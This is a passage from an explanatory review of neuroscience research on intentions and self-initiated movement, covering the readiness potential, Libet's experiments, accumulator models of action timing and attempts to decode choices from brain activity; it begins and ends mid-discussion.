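Schurger and Uithol's most radical suggestion is that intentions are hard to find in the brain because they are not brain states. On their account, people watch a continuous stream of behaviour, pick out the part that interests them, call it an action and explain it by an intention. Since the action looks like a single unit, people assume that a single thing inside the person caused it. In support, Schurger and Uithol cite the philosopher Joshua Knobe, who found that people's judgements of whether an action was intentional depend partly on whether its outcome was good or bad, whereas a brain state at the time of the action can't depend on an observer's opinion of the result.

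This point creates a problem for the paper's own thought experiment. If attributions of intention depend partly on the observer, no brain event could match them perfectly, so the researcher's search would fail even in a brain that had a distinct, localised intention behind every action. Biased judgements also don't show that there is nothing to judge, since observers can misjudge how much pain a stranger is in when the pain is real.

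### How exactly must the event recur?

The requirement of "the very same" event may also be too strict. Single neurons could fire differently each time while a pattern across thousands of them, or a coarser quantity such as their average firing rate, stayed the same. By List and Menzies' definition, the coarser variable would then be the better candidate for the cause. Requiring identical firing would probably also prevent researchers from identifying the neural activity involved in seeing a red apple or remembering a name.

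Schurger and Uithol expect that researchers may find candidates for intentions when they tightly restrict the context or average their data, but warn against reading much into them. This warning is sound for averages over many trials or people, which can show a pattern that no single brain ever produced. It applies less to an average over many neurons at one moment in one trial, because that average could itself drive the movement. Researchers could test this by replacing one firing pattern with another that has the same average, as in the example of the monkey. *No Central Executive?* (2025) describes new decision studies that combine some of the necessary tools, including dense recordings, optogenetics (the use of light to switch neurons on or off) and theories of how populations of neurons behave.

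A coarse variable of this kind would make the intention a real cause of the action, but the action might still have no single starting point. If the variable depended on activity in several areas and built up gradually, the action would not begin at any exact place or moment.

### Plans for later

Schurger and Uithol discuss only immediate actions. They leave open whether distal intentions, which are intentions to act later, cause later actions, and they prefer not to assume such states while a simpler explanation might be available. It's hard to see what that explanation would be. In *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?*, Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues (2023) give the example of Dr. M, who wants to go to two parties held at the same time the next day, one in San Diego and one in San Francisco. After some thought, he decides on San Diego and starts making travel arrangements.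 Something in him has to preserve the plan until he leaves.

Uithol and colleagues argue that the prefrontal processes behind extended plans are constantly updated and sensitive to context, unlike the intentions of the received picture. But they still want neuroscience to explain how a changing brain produces states "stable enough to plan and control action", and a defender of distal intentions needs little more than such states. The woman at the table formed a plan when she agreed to take part, and that plan fits the received picture better than anything that happens just before each press.

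### What defenders of intentions can accept

Mele defines an intention as an executive attitude towards a plan, one whose basic function is to get the plan carried out. Dr. M wanted to go to both parties, but it was his intention, not either want, that settled what he would do. This definition does not require an intention to be conscious, to occupy one spot in the brain or to involve the same neurons each time, so Mele can accept most of Schurger and Uithol's evidence.

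Mele and Schurger both co-wrote Triggiani and colleagues' review, which treats intentions as brain states and lists the onset of a proximal intention among the events leading to a movement. The review also notes that brain processes last tens or hundreds of milliseconds, so "the time" of an intention could mean its start, its end or something in between.

Mele's definition could be too easy to satisfy. If any process that ends in a movement counted as an intention, it would be trivial that intentions cause actions. His distinction between wanting and intending reduces this risk. In Cisek's competition, for example, the activity for an action that is still competing would resemble a want, and only the activity that settles which action to take would qualify as an intention.

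### A complaint about the question itself

Nachev and Hacker (2014), in *The neural antecedents to voluntary action*, object that many of the experiments rest on a conceptual confusion. They compare a confused hypothesis to a calculation with an unnoticed division by zero, which more data cannot fix. In their view, an intention has no onset to measure. It is not a feeling, and it persists while a person sleeps. They add that most voluntary actions have no preceding intention. A decision does happen at a time, but not one that can be specified to the millisecond, just as lunch can be at one o'clock without being at one o'clock, 10 seconds and 25 milliseconds.

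Nachev and Hacker also reject the assumption that the earliest brain event is the most important. It may be in a simple chain, where each step depends on the one before. But the brain works largely in parallel, and if early activity predicts an action with 10% accuracy and later activity predicts it with 90% accuracy, coming first doesn't make the early activity the real cause. They note that being born with a primate brain comes before any thought and predicts, with at least 50% certainty, that a creature will avoid spiders.

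Nachev and Hacker recommend testing directly whether a person could have withheld an action. Just before a participant moves, an unpredictable signal tells her to do something else or to stop. People can typically do either in about 200 milliseconds. Nachev and Hacker conclude that brain activity more than about 200 milliseconds before a movement cannot make the movement involuntary, because the person could still override it.

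That seems right, but they then say that if a person can act against what the earlier activity predicts, the activity did not cause the movement. This assumes that causing an action means making it inevitable. A dropped match can cause a forest fire that a passer-by could have stamped out. Similarly, activity one second before the woman pressed may have caused the press even if she could have stopped herself, provided she would not have pressed then without that activity.

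### Is there a decision stage at all?

The psychologist Tom James rejects the idea of a separate stage between sensing and acting. He makes the full argument in *Sensorimotor Mechanisms of Decisions and Actions*, which circulated in July 2025 and appeared in the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience* in 2026. He criticises four common assumptions about simple decisions: that the brain processes them in discrete stages, that each stage causes the next, that the decisions are volitional, and that they depend on internal representations of the world. He excludes decisions that involve lengthy reasoning. Indiana University's *We do not have a decider in our brain* summarises his argument for a general audience.

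A diner who points to a dish on a menu seems to read, deliberate and then act. While reading, she also makes dozens of eye movements, and as she points, her trunk muscles adjust to keep her upright. She selects each of these movements from many possible ones without deliberating. James thinks that loops between sensing and acting can explain these selections, and may also explain the pointing.

His model is a robot with a few simple reflexes. It turns towards any target it senses, and when it hits something it reverses and turns away. The robot doesn't follow walls in an ordinary environment, but it starts to when most of the targets are in small alcoves along the walls, as though it had adopted a strategy. Nobody built wall-following into it, so the placement of the targets is one cause of the behaviour. This shows that behaviour can look strategic without a part that makes strategies, but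 it doesn't settle whether the brain has such a part.

James also makes a stronger claim, that decisions never cause actions. He accepts that people make decisions but regards a decision as a non-physical description of neural activity, much as a centre of gravity is a description of an object. An object's centre of gravity can be moved only by moving the object or its parts. He concludes that neural activity causes both the decision and the action, and that believing otherwise means accepting dualism, the view that something non-physical acts on the body.

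The analogy can support the opposite conclusion. A bus on a slope tips over once its centre of gravity is no longer above the area between its wheels, whichever passengers and bags put it there. By List and Menzies' definition, the position of the centre of gravity made the difference, and nothing non-physical had to push the bus. A decision could cause an action in the same sense if it is a feature that many detailed patterns of neural activity share.

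James comes close to allowing this. He says that a goal can't cause an action but a reference signal can, a reference signal being a physical signal in the nervous system that sets the target value for a feedback loop. Someone who thinks the goal is the reference signal could accept his account of the loops and still say that goals cause actions.

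## Brain activity recorded before self-initiated movements

Schurger and Uithol put the commitment to act about 150 milliseconds before a self-initiated movement. In 1983, Benjamin Libet had concluded that the brain decides several hundred milliseconds earlier. Both conclusions are interpretations of the readiness potential, a slow change in scalp voltage.

### The readiness potential and Libet's clock

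Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered the readiness potential in 1965. They asked people to repeat a movement at irregular intervals of between 15 and about 25 seconds. When they aligned the recordings to each movement and averaged them, they found that the voltage over the motor areas slowly became more negative, starting a second or more before the movement. They took this as a sign that the brain was planning and preparing to move. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene point out in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (2012) that keeping to such intervals also requires people to estimate time, which may itself add brain activity.

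Libet and his colleagues dropped the intervals and had participants make a single movement per trial, whenever they liked. Participants watched a dot circling a clock face and afterwards reported where it had been when they first felt the urge to move. Their instructions were to "let the urge to act appear on its own at any time". Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, wonder what participants were supposed to do if no urge came.

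On average, people reported the urge about 200 milliseconds before they moved. The readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge, according to *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain*. Libet inferred that the brain starts a voluntary action unconsciously, but he thought that a person who became aware of the urge could still consciously veto the movement.

The inference assumes that people can report the time of an urge accurately, which is disputed. It also assumes that the brain has decided to move by the time the readiness potential begins. *The performance of mind* observes that Libet's participants had already consciously decided to move. So even if both assumptions are true, the experiment concerns only the exact moment at which they moved.

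Single neurons show a similar build-up. In 2011 Itzhak Fried and colleagues published recordings of 1,019 neurons in 12 epilepsy patients who performed a version of Libet's task. In roughly the 1.5 seconds before the reported urge, more and more neurons began firing faster or slower, particularly in the supplementary motor area. According to *Selection and inhibition mechanisms for human voluntary action decisions*, when patients chose which hand to move, neurons on the opposite side of the brain from that hand increased their firing more. A program using the activity of 256 neurons from the supplementary motor area could detect an upcoming decision with more than 80% accuracy 700 milliseconds before the reported urge.

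These recordings make it unlikely that the readiness potential is only an artifact of scalp electrodes, but they don't show that the brain had already decided to move. As Schurger and colleagues note, the program had to judge whether a stretch of recording came from early or late in the run-up to a movement, and every run-up ended in a movement. Finding out whether the same activity also occurs when no movement follows would require recordings of people who do not move.

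### A noisy signal and a threshold

Schurger and colleagues proposed that the build-up is mostly background noise. They borrowed a model from research on perception, in which the brain adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold and the person acts. For example, a driver who sees a vague shape in fog needs to look for a while before deciding that it is a car and braking. Someone who presses a button for no particular reason has no such evidence, but Schurger and colleagues suggested that the brain uses the same mechanism.

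The model tracks one quantity, x, which stands for activity in the motor system. It starts each trial at 0 and changes at every small time step by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

When x reaches the threshold β, the brain commits to the movement. The other symbols have these meanings and published values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| I | steady input, reflecting the general demand to move at some point | 0.11 |
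| k | leak, the rate at which x drains away | 0.5 |
| ξ | a random number, drawn afresh at each step from a bell curve centred on 0 | varies |
| c | size of the noise | 0.1 |
| Δt | length of a step, in seconds | 0.001 |
| β | threshold | 0.298 |

The leak grows with x, so x cannot keep rising on the steady input alone. Without noise, it stops when the input and the leak balance:

I = kx, so x = I/k = 0.11/0.5 = 0.22

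This is below the threshold of 0.298, so without noise the movement would never happen. With noise, x fluctuates around 0.22 once it has settled, with a standard deviation of c/√(2k) = 0.1. A rise of only 0.078 then triggers a movement, which happens fairly often. If the threshold were twice as high, x would have to rise by almost four standard deviations, and Schurger and colleagues report that it would essentially never reach the threshold.

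The steady input and the noise act together throughout, rather than the input first lifting x close to the threshold and the noise then pushing it across. Bogler and colleagues showed this by running the model 10,000 times. The average takes about 5 seconds to get near its final level, and x had already crossed the threshold by then in 52.7% of trials.

Bogler and colleagues also added up how much the steady input and the noise had each contributed by the moment the signal crossed the threshold, before subtracting the leak. The steady input had contributed 0.7 on average and the noise about 0. They compare the input to a strong person pushing on a stuck door, and the noise to a weak person whose slight rattling finally makes it open. But this method is bound to make the noise look unimportant, because noise that is negative as often as positive adds up to roughly zero over many trials, even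 if it determines the timing of every one. Bogler and colleagues accept that, in this model, only the noise explains why some trials last longer than others.

The woman's agreement to take part supplies the steady input, and without it she would probably have sat at the table for a very long time without pressing. If the noise had been different, she would have pressed at another moment. By the "but for" test, then, the input is a cause of her pressing at all, and the noise is a cause of her pressing when she did. Schurger and colleagues call the causal role of the build-up "incidental" because nothing directs it at producing a movement. It can still be a cause, as a gust of wind can cause a door to slam.

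Whether the model needs noise to reach the threshold depends on the published values. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, replaced the original noise with noise that has longer-lasting fluctuations, which is closer to what researchers record in brains. Bogler and colleagues point out that in this version I is 0.1, k is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.1256. The steady level is then 0.167, so the input alone would bring the model to the threshold after about 2.3 seconds. Noise would still make the timing vary from trial to trial.

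### Why the average rises

Suppose someone finds every share whose price has just reached £10 for the first time, and averages their prices on each day of the preceding month. The average will climb towards £10 even if each price moved at random, because the sample includes only shares that reached £10 and leaves out those that climbed to £9.80 and fell back.

Researchers who average backwards from a movement select their recordings in the same way. In the model, x is at the threshold when the brain commits to the movement. A few milliseconds earlier, x must have been close to the threshold, because each step changes it only slightly. Several seconds earlier, it could have been almost anywhere, so the average is close to its ordinary level. Between these times the average forms a smooth ramp, which looks like a readiness potential once inverted to match the negative voltage. Nothing unusual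 needs to have happened on any single trial when the ramp began.

The average changes gradually before the crossing only because the fluctuations are slow. If x jumped to an unrelated value at every step, the average would be flat until the moment of crossing. With a leak of 0.5, a fluctuation shrinks by about 63% on average in two seconds, roughly as long as the readiness potential lasts.

Schurger and colleagues tested the model by repeating Libet's experiment. They chose the values of I, k and β to fit how long participants waited before pressing, then used the same values to predict the readiness potential. The prediction closely matched the average readiness potential of 14 participants from 3 seconds to 150 milliseconds before the press (r² = 0.96). This is impressive because they had not adjusted those values to fit the brain recordings, but it does not show that the model fits single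 trials.

### Interrupting people with a click

If the model is right, the fluctuations go on all the time, even when no movement follows. Schurger and colleagues looked for them by adding surprise clicks to Libet's task, in a version they named *Libetus interruptus*. Participants still pressed whenever they liked, but if they heard a click first, they had to press as fast as possible. Someone whose motor activity was close to the threshold when the click came should react faster.

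In 13 participants, the researchers compared the fastest third of these reactions with the slowest third. During the half second before the click, the voltage was more negative before fast reactions than before slow ones. Participants could not predict the click, so they could not have been preparing for it. To exclude trials in which participants were already about to press when the click came, the researchers told them to say "coincidence" whenever this happened, which removed about 4% of trials. The fast reactions also did not come later in the trial than the slow ones, as they would have if people had become readier to move the longer they waited.

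The experiment shows that activity resembling the start of a readiness potential can occur without a decision to move at that moment. It doesn't show that the activity is random, since any build-up towards a threshold, random or not, would speed up a reaction to a click.

The model also leaves open where slow fluctuations come from, since single neurons fluctuate much faster. Medical Xpress' *New study reveals the signals in your brain that initiate spontaneous actions* (2024) describes a simulated network of neurons that Jake Gavenas, Uri Maoz and Schurger used to address this question. Its neurons formed clusters, and some of the connections between them acted slowly. The network as a whole produced ramps that began about two seconds before crossing a threshold, although no single neuron worked on that timescale. Simulated neurons that ramped together already had correlated firing before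 the ramp, and the researchers found the same pattern in recordings from the human medial frontal cortex. This makes the noise explanation more plausible, although neurons that shared an input from some earlier decision might also fire together.

### Did the brain decide early or late?

*Spontaneous emergence of slow ramping prior to decision states* (Griffin, Schurger and Garagnani, 2025) describes a continuing debate between two accounts of the readiness potential. In the early-decision account, the readiness potential follows a decision and reflects preparation to carry it out. In the late-decision account, it comes before the decision, which happens when activity crosses the threshold.

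Several other events at about the time of the supposed crossing support the late account. Around 150 milliseconds before the press, the voltage becomes lopsided, with more activity on the side of the brain opposite the moving hand. In earlier experiments, this imbalance reached a critical level only when people moved, not when they prepared a movement and then held it back. The motor cortex also abruptly becomes easier to excite. In Schurger and colleagues' experiment, the average reported urge came 152 milliseconds before the press.

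The late account would also explain why Libet's participants, who could time a touch on the skin to within about 50 milliseconds, seemed to notice their own decisions hundreds of milliseconds late. If the decision happens when brain activity reaches the threshold, they noticed it at about the time they made it.

A rival model, the linear ballistic accumulator, supports the early account. Each trial begins with a random starting level and a random speed, and activity then rises in a straight line until it reaches the threshold, so the moment of movement is fixed from the beginning. Bogler and colleagues found that this model also produces realistic waiting times and readiness potentials. It predicts the result with the clicks too, because activity is closer to the threshold when a click comes late in the rise. They add that nobody has directly measured the fluctuations that are supposed to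 trigger a movement.

Some animal recordings fit the idea that the timing of a movement is set early. In one experiment, rats could wait for a large reward or give up and take a small one. The activity of certain neurons in their motor cortex predicted how long they would wait, and Bogler and colleagues note that most of this information appeared around the start of the trial or before it. *Ramp-to-threshold dynamics in a hindbrain population controls the timing of spontaneous saccades* reports that the slope of a ramp in the activity of hindbrain neurons predicted reasonably well when a spontaneous eye movement would come. The slope was already informative a few seconds after the ramp began.

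If the readiness potential contains specific information, that would also favour preparation. Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues (2025), in *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction of action outcome*, had 36 people press a button at their own pace and varied how predictable the result was. They concluded that the signal reflects what people expect the press to produce. Pure noise would not reflect such expectations. A defender of the late account could reply that the expectation affects the steady input, or that it adds its own signal to the accumulator's.

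Brain imaging seems to place the start of this activity even earlier. Sakata, Itoh and colleagues (2017), in *Slow Accumulations of Neural Activities in Multiple Cortical Regions Precede Self-Initiation*, scanned 20 men who squeezed a ball two or three times a minute, whenever they felt the urge. Activity rose early in the supplementary motor area, in parietal and frontal areas, and even in the visual and auditory cortex, although the men were only looking at an unchanging cross. The researchers estimate that this build-up began about ten seconds before the squeeze. That is probably too early, because the blood signal began to rise 5 seconds before the movement, and they added 5 seconds for the delay between brain activity and the peak of the blood response, when they should have used the shorter delay to its first rise. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, but the spread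 of the activity fits Schurger and Uithol's view that no single area starts an action.

Researchers have not settled which account is right. *Probing for intentions*, published in 2025, still describes the readiness potential's role in starting actions as contested. But Libet's inference looks weak on both models, because neither treats the start of the readiness potential as the moment of decision. In the accumulator model, the decision comes at the end of the readiness potential, while in the ballistic model the timing is set at the start of the trial, often many seconds before the press. Even a timing set in advance need not be a commitment, since the person might still cancel the press.

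In principle, an experimenter could tell the models apart by giving the activity a small push during a trial. In the leaky accumulator, most of the effect would fade within a few seconds, so an early push would hardly change when the person moved. In the ballistic model the effect would not fade, so an early push would make the movement happen earlier by as much as a late push would.

### Choices that matter

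Libet's participants had no reason to press at one moment instead of another. If noise settles such choices, it might do so only because nothing else does. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) therefore compared arbitrary choices with ones that had consequences.

In one experiment, 18 people saw the names of two charities and were asked to press a left or right key as soon as they had decided between them. In some blocks of trials, the charity they picked could receive $1,000. In others, both charities would receive $500 whichever key they pressed. People took 2.33 seconds on average when the choice mattered and 0.99 seconds when it didn't. When it mattered, 91% of choices matched their earlier ratings of the charities, compared with 52% when it didn't, which is about what guessing would give.

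A clear readiness potential preceded the arbitrary choices. Before the deliberate ones, the average voltage over the last half second did not differ significantly from zero. The downward slope over the last second was nearly seven times as steep for arbitrary choices as for deliberate ones. The difference remained when the researchers compared the half of participants who were fastest at deliberate choices with the half who were slowest at arbitrary ones, so slow decisions alone don't seem to explain it.

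Maoz and colleagues had predicted this from the accumulator model. When a person strongly prefers one charity, the preference drives the decision and noise has little effect. The result is a good reason not to extend Libet's conclusion to choices of a career or a partner, but it is weaker evidence that deliberate choices have no readiness potential. Their first statistical test of its absence was inconclusive, and a second, with a different voltage baseline, gave only moderate support. Five of the 18 participants showed a significant downward slope before deliberate choices. A missing readiness potential also wouldn't show that conscious thought caused the choice, since other unconscious activity could have caused it.

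Besides changing the stakes, the experiment had participants choose which key to press in response to two names on a screen, whereas Libet's participants chose when to move. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, gave people a reason to choose when to act. Their participants watched randomly moving dots and waited for them to start moving together to the left or right. A correct response earned 2p, but the wait could last up to a minute. At any time, participants could press both keys to skip the wait and collect 1p. Because the session lasted an hour, skipping could be worthwhile.

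The 22 participants included in the analysis each chose to skip about 108 times, after waiting 7.3 seconds on average. In other blocks, they had to skip when a cross on the screen turned red. The researchers matched the timing of these signals to the participants' own earlier skips. A readiness potential appeared before the skips that participants chose to make, but not before those they made in response to the red cross.

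So the signal occurs before actions that people have a reason to perform. Together with the charity experiment, this suggests that the signal may have more to do with being free to choose when to act than with a lack of reasons. The comparison is tentative because the two tasks differ in many other ways. Also, although participants had a reason to skip, they probably had little reason to skip at 7.3 seconds instead of 7.1.

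Khalighinejad and colleagues also measured how much the brain signal varied from trial to trial. The recordings became more alike as a skip approached, and over roughly the last 1.5 seconds they converged more before chosen skips than before commanded ones. Some of this convergence is automatic, because the researchers set every recording to the same voltage at the moment of the skip, but they did this in both conditions, so it can't explain the difference. A general difference between the two kinds of block can't explain it either, because the recordings were equally variable before the dots started moving together.

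The accumulator reproduced this pattern only when the researchers let the size of the noise, c, change during a trial. In the best fits, c fell by 0.03 on average before chosen skips and rose by 0.02 before commanded ones. This complicates the late-decision account, since a steady fall in noise looks like preparation. The accumulator's activity still crosses the threshold at a random moment, but the model doesn't include a cause for the earlier fall in noise.

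### Free and forced choices

A free choice may also be less distinctive than it seems. Fong, Garrett and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from 49 adults in Melbourne for *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes*. On some trials participants saw two balloons of different colours and picked the one they wanted, and on others they saw a single balloon and had to pick it. They pressed a button as soon as they had chosen.

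Fong and colleagues tracked a positive voltage that, in studies of perception, rises as evidence accumulates. *Are Your Choices Really Yours?* (Fong and Feuerriegel, 2026) compares it to a loading bar. The voltage reached the same peak just before free and forced choices, and climbed faster when people decided faster. The team also tracked brain rhythms that reflect how ready a particular hand is to move. Neither signal differed reliably in size between the two kinds of choice, and Fong and colleagues conclude that people form voluntary choices by gradual accumulation, as they do perceptual ones.

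This supports Schurger and colleagues' assumption that the brain uses one mechanism for both. It is weaker evidence about when a self-initiated action begins, because the balloons on the screen were people's cue to start choosing. Choosing between two colours also matters about as little as choosing when to press a button, so such a free choice may not have differed much from a forced one to begin with.

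Fong and Feuerriegel argue that a free choice is still a person's own, because the evidence behind it comes from her preferences, goals and experiences. That may well be true, but the height of the signal can't show it, because two people could have identical signals even if one chose red out of a lifelong preference and the other picked at random.

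## Predicting movements and choices from brain activity

If the brain settles on a movement a second or more before it happens, a computer should be able to predict the movement from the right brain activity. Researchers test this by decoding, in which they train a program called a classifier to tell from brain activity what a person or animal is about to do.

The researcher first gives the classifier recordings labelled with their outcomes, such as "left press" or "right press". The classifier finds a rule that separates the two groups, and the researcher tests the rule on recordings not used in training. Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, divided each person's scans into ten runs, trained the classifier on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every run had been the test run. With two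 equally common outcomes, guessing is right 50% of the time, so accuracy reliably above 50% means that the activity contains some information about the outcome.

### Left or right

In the best-known study of this kind, Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008, *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*) used fMRI to scan people while they watched a stream of letters that changed every half second. Whenever they felt the urge, they chose a left or right button and pressed it at once. They then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. On average they pressed about 22 seconds into the trial, and they reported making 88.6% of their decisions in the last second before the press.

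The classifier could distinguish left presses from right ones 7 seconds before the reported decision, using activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain. Because blood flow responds slowly to neural activity, Soon and colleagues estimated that the activity itself occurred up to 10 seconds before the decision. A region of the parietal cortex also carried information about the choice. Neither region became more active overall, so the information was in the fine pattern of activity within each. The classifier could also predict the timing of the decision as early as about 5 seconds beforehand, mainly using activity in the supplementary motor area (SMA) and pre-SMA.

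*Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism* explains why this looks like a harder challenge to free choice than Libet's experiment. The readiness potential might help bring about a decision without favouring any option, whereas this signal concerns which option the person picks. On the strong interpretation, set out in *Free Will and Neuroscience*, an unconscious process has already "decided" while the person still thinks the choice is open.

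The accuracy was low, though, never rising much above 60% in the regions that predicted the choice early. Bode and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 people in a more powerful scanner and reached 57%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Perhaps the brain had already settled on a button and the scanner measured that decision imprecisely. Or perhaps the early activity only made one choice more likely. Someone who slightly favors the left button might press it 57 times in 100 and still be undecided until the last moment. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these possibilities. Decoding was more accurate in the motor areas while people were pressing, but activity there may simply be easier to decode.

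People's earlier choices predict their next one about as well as the scans do. *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices* (Soon, Allefeld and colleagues, 2014), a reply to critics, reports that a program given only a person's previous button press could predict the next with 62–64% accuracy, partly because some people slightly preferred one button. Few would conclude from this that each press determines the next.

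Critics had suggested that the early brain signal was left over from the previous choice. Soon and colleagues tested this by training the classifier to identify the previous choice from the same activity. If the signal were left over, the classifier should have identified the previous choice more accurately than it predicted the coming one, but they found no information about the previous choice. The signal therefore seems to concern the coming choice, and a slight bias toward one option is enough to explain it.

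### Lever pulls in mice

Animals can supply many more trials than people. For *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice*, Mitelut, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained six thirsty mice to pull a lever for water without any cue. A camera recorded calcium signals, which rise when neurons fire, across the upper surface of the cortex. A classifier had to distinguish activity before a pull from activity in randomly chosen stretches of the same session.

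How early a pull could be predicted depended heavily on the analysis. For pulls at least 3 seconds after the previous rewarded one, prediction succeeded an average of 2.9 to 6.9 seconds ahead, depending on the mouse. But the mice pulled often, so activity from one pull could help to predict the next. When the researchers kept only pulls that followed 15 seconds without a pull, the averages fell to between 1.6 and 3.1 seconds. Filtering out fast fluctuations raised them again, to between 3 and 7 seconds.

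Activity from the whole recorded area allowed earlier prediction than activity from any single region. Mitelut and colleagues conclude that the activity has structure beyond random noise and supports a causal role several seconds before the action. Even if this structure is real, it may not be a decision to pull. For example, the mice tended to move less before a pull, so the classifier may partly have detected their stillness. A more general problem affects any slowly changing signal.

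### How a slow signal seems to predict

In a simple model, a marker moves at random between three positions: low, middle and high. At each step it has an equal chance of going up or down, and if it would go past either end it stays where it is. A press occurs only when the marker is high and a separate random draw, with a 1 in 100 chance at each step, succeeds on the same step, so no press is determined before the step on which it occurs.

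Over a long run, the marker spends a third of its time in each position. A researcher now collects all the presses, looks back from each one, and asks a classifier to tell the marker's position shortly before a press from its position much earlier:

| Steps before the press | Low | Middle | High | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 54% |
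| 2 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 58% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

One step before a press, for instance, the marker can't be low. The rule "low means early, anything else means late" therefore gets all the late positions right and a third of the early ones:

(100% + 33%) / 2 ≈ 67%

The accuracy climbs as though a decision were forming, but someone watching the marker without knowing whether a press was coming would predict presses far less accurately. When the marker is at middle or high, the chance of a press at the next step is 1/2 × 1/100, or 1 in 200, so if she predicted a press every time, she would be wrong 199 times out of 200.

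The researcher does better because she has selected only moments that led to a press and because the marker changes slowly. The average ramps up in the accumulator model for the same reasons.

Rusconi and Valleriani (2016), in *Predict or classify*, demonstrated this with a simulated walker that wandered between two walls. Each wall had a button that worked only at rare, random moments. They trained a classifier to tell left presses from right ones, as Soon and colleagues had done, and its accuracy rose above 50% well before the press. In a larger room, which the walker took longer to cross, accuracy rose even earlier.

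Slow drift might therefore explain part of the early signal in Soon and colleagues' study. It might also explain why filtering helped with the mice, because removing fast fluctuations leaves a slower signal. But filtering can also reveal a real signal by removing noise.

### Trials that end without a movement

Many researchers, including Fried and colleagues, have trained a classifier to distinguish brain activity just before a movement from activity earlier in the same trial, using only trials in which a movement occurred.

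In *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, Jeay-Bizot and colleagues (2026) obtained such trials with a slideshow of nature photographs. Before each picture, the word "manual" or "automatic" appeared. In manual trials, participants looked at the picture for at least about 3 seconds, without counting, and pressed a button whenever they wanted the next one. In automatic trials, they waited for the computer to change the picture. Both kinds of trial ended with the same event on the screen, and they lasted about equally long because the computer drew its waiting times from the participant's times in manual trials.

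The analysis included EEG recordings from 15 people, who each completed between 350 and 1,400 trials. The classifier combined 200 simple rules, each of which checked whether one feature of the signal was above a certain value. It examined half a second of data at a time, in windows that moved forward by 0.02 seconds. The researchers scored it by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen manual trial as more likely to contain a press than a randomly chosen automatic one. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

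The averaged voltage before presses drifted slowly negative, as in earlier experiments. The researchers dated the start of this drift in three ways, and did the same for the classifier's success:

| Method | Start of the averaged drift | Start of successful classification |
|---|---|---|
| Last crossing of the baseline | 1.13 s before the press | 0.44 s before |
| Point containing 90% of the later area | 0.77 s before | 0.34 s before |
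| First sustained significant difference | 0.53 s before | 0.10 s before |

The drift began well before the classifier could tell the trials apart, by every method. A few participants produced most of the early rise in the classifier's average score. For the median participant, the classifier became consistently correct only 0.085 seconds before the press. The average score reached 0.87 just after the press.

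When the researchers instead compared the last moments before a press with a window about 3 seconds before it, the same classifier succeeded one to two seconds earlier. It also seemed to succeed early on two sets of simulated data. One was generated by the accumulator model, and the other was pink noise, which consists mostly of slow fluctuations and contained no movement or decision.

The average voltage also drifted somewhat before automatic picture changes, so part of what looks like preparation to move may be expectation of the next picture. The researchers also tested three people on a task closer to Libet's, and in the matched trials asked them to notice urges to press without acting on them. The results were similar. In the main experiment, neither a neural-network classifier nor a classifier that used only the slope of the voltage did any better.

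### Could the scalp recordings have missed an early decision?

The journal eLife published the unrevised study with two reviews. One reviewer praised the matched trials but objected that the main claim depends on a failure to find a difference in only 15 people. Detecting the large signal at the moment of a press doesn't show that the classifier would have detected a small signal half a second earlier. The average score was slightly above chance before the last 0.1 seconds, though not significantly. The reviewer also thought some steps in processing the recordings might have added noise.

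This reviewer was also concerned that a score plotted at 0.1 seconds before the press uses data going back to 0.6 seconds. This seems less serious. A window ending at 0.2 seconds contains most of the same data, so the improvement probably depends on what happens in the last fraction of a second.

The study's data give another reason for caution. While the word "manual" or "automatic" was on the screen, the classifier could distinguish the two kinds of trial, with individual scores peaking at about 0.65. Two seconds before the press it no longer could, although participants presumably still knew which kind of trial they were in. If the recordings didn't capture that knowledge, they could also have missed an early commitment to press. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues accept that individual neurons might carry such a commitment.

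The accumulator model has a similar problem. In the marker example, the marker is never low just before a press, so presses would be as easy to tell from trials that a computer ended at random as from the earlier window. An accumulator should likewise be higher before a press than before an automatic picture change, so the late-decision account also predicts some early success, unless the scalp signal is too noisy to show it. The researchers' simulation could not reveal this because they drew both groups of simulated trials from the same process and labelled them at random.

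For at least one participant, classification succeeded about as early as the average drift began. The researchers replied that they had claimed only that an early average signal doesn't guarantee early classification, not that early classification was impossible. The second reviewer pointed out that the two kinds of trial differ in whether a movement occurs, so the experiment can't show when an intention forms.

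The study therefore removes a reason for believing in early decisions without ruling them out. Jeay-Bizot (2026) includes it in the dissertation *From intention to action* and concludes that nobody has yet shown that decisions are present in brain data before people are aware of them. In another study in the dissertation, the early signals did not indicate people's choices when the decisions felt spontaneous. This conflicts with the strong interpretation of Soon and colleagues' result.

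### Cancelling a predicted movement

If early brain activity commits a person to moving, she should be unable to stop once it has begun. *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues, 2015) tested this in a "duel" between people and a computer. According to *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, each of ten participants won a point for pressing a floor button with one foot while a light was green, and lost a point for pressing it after the light turned red. At first the computer turned the light red at random times. Later it monitored their EEG and turned the light red when it predicted a movement.

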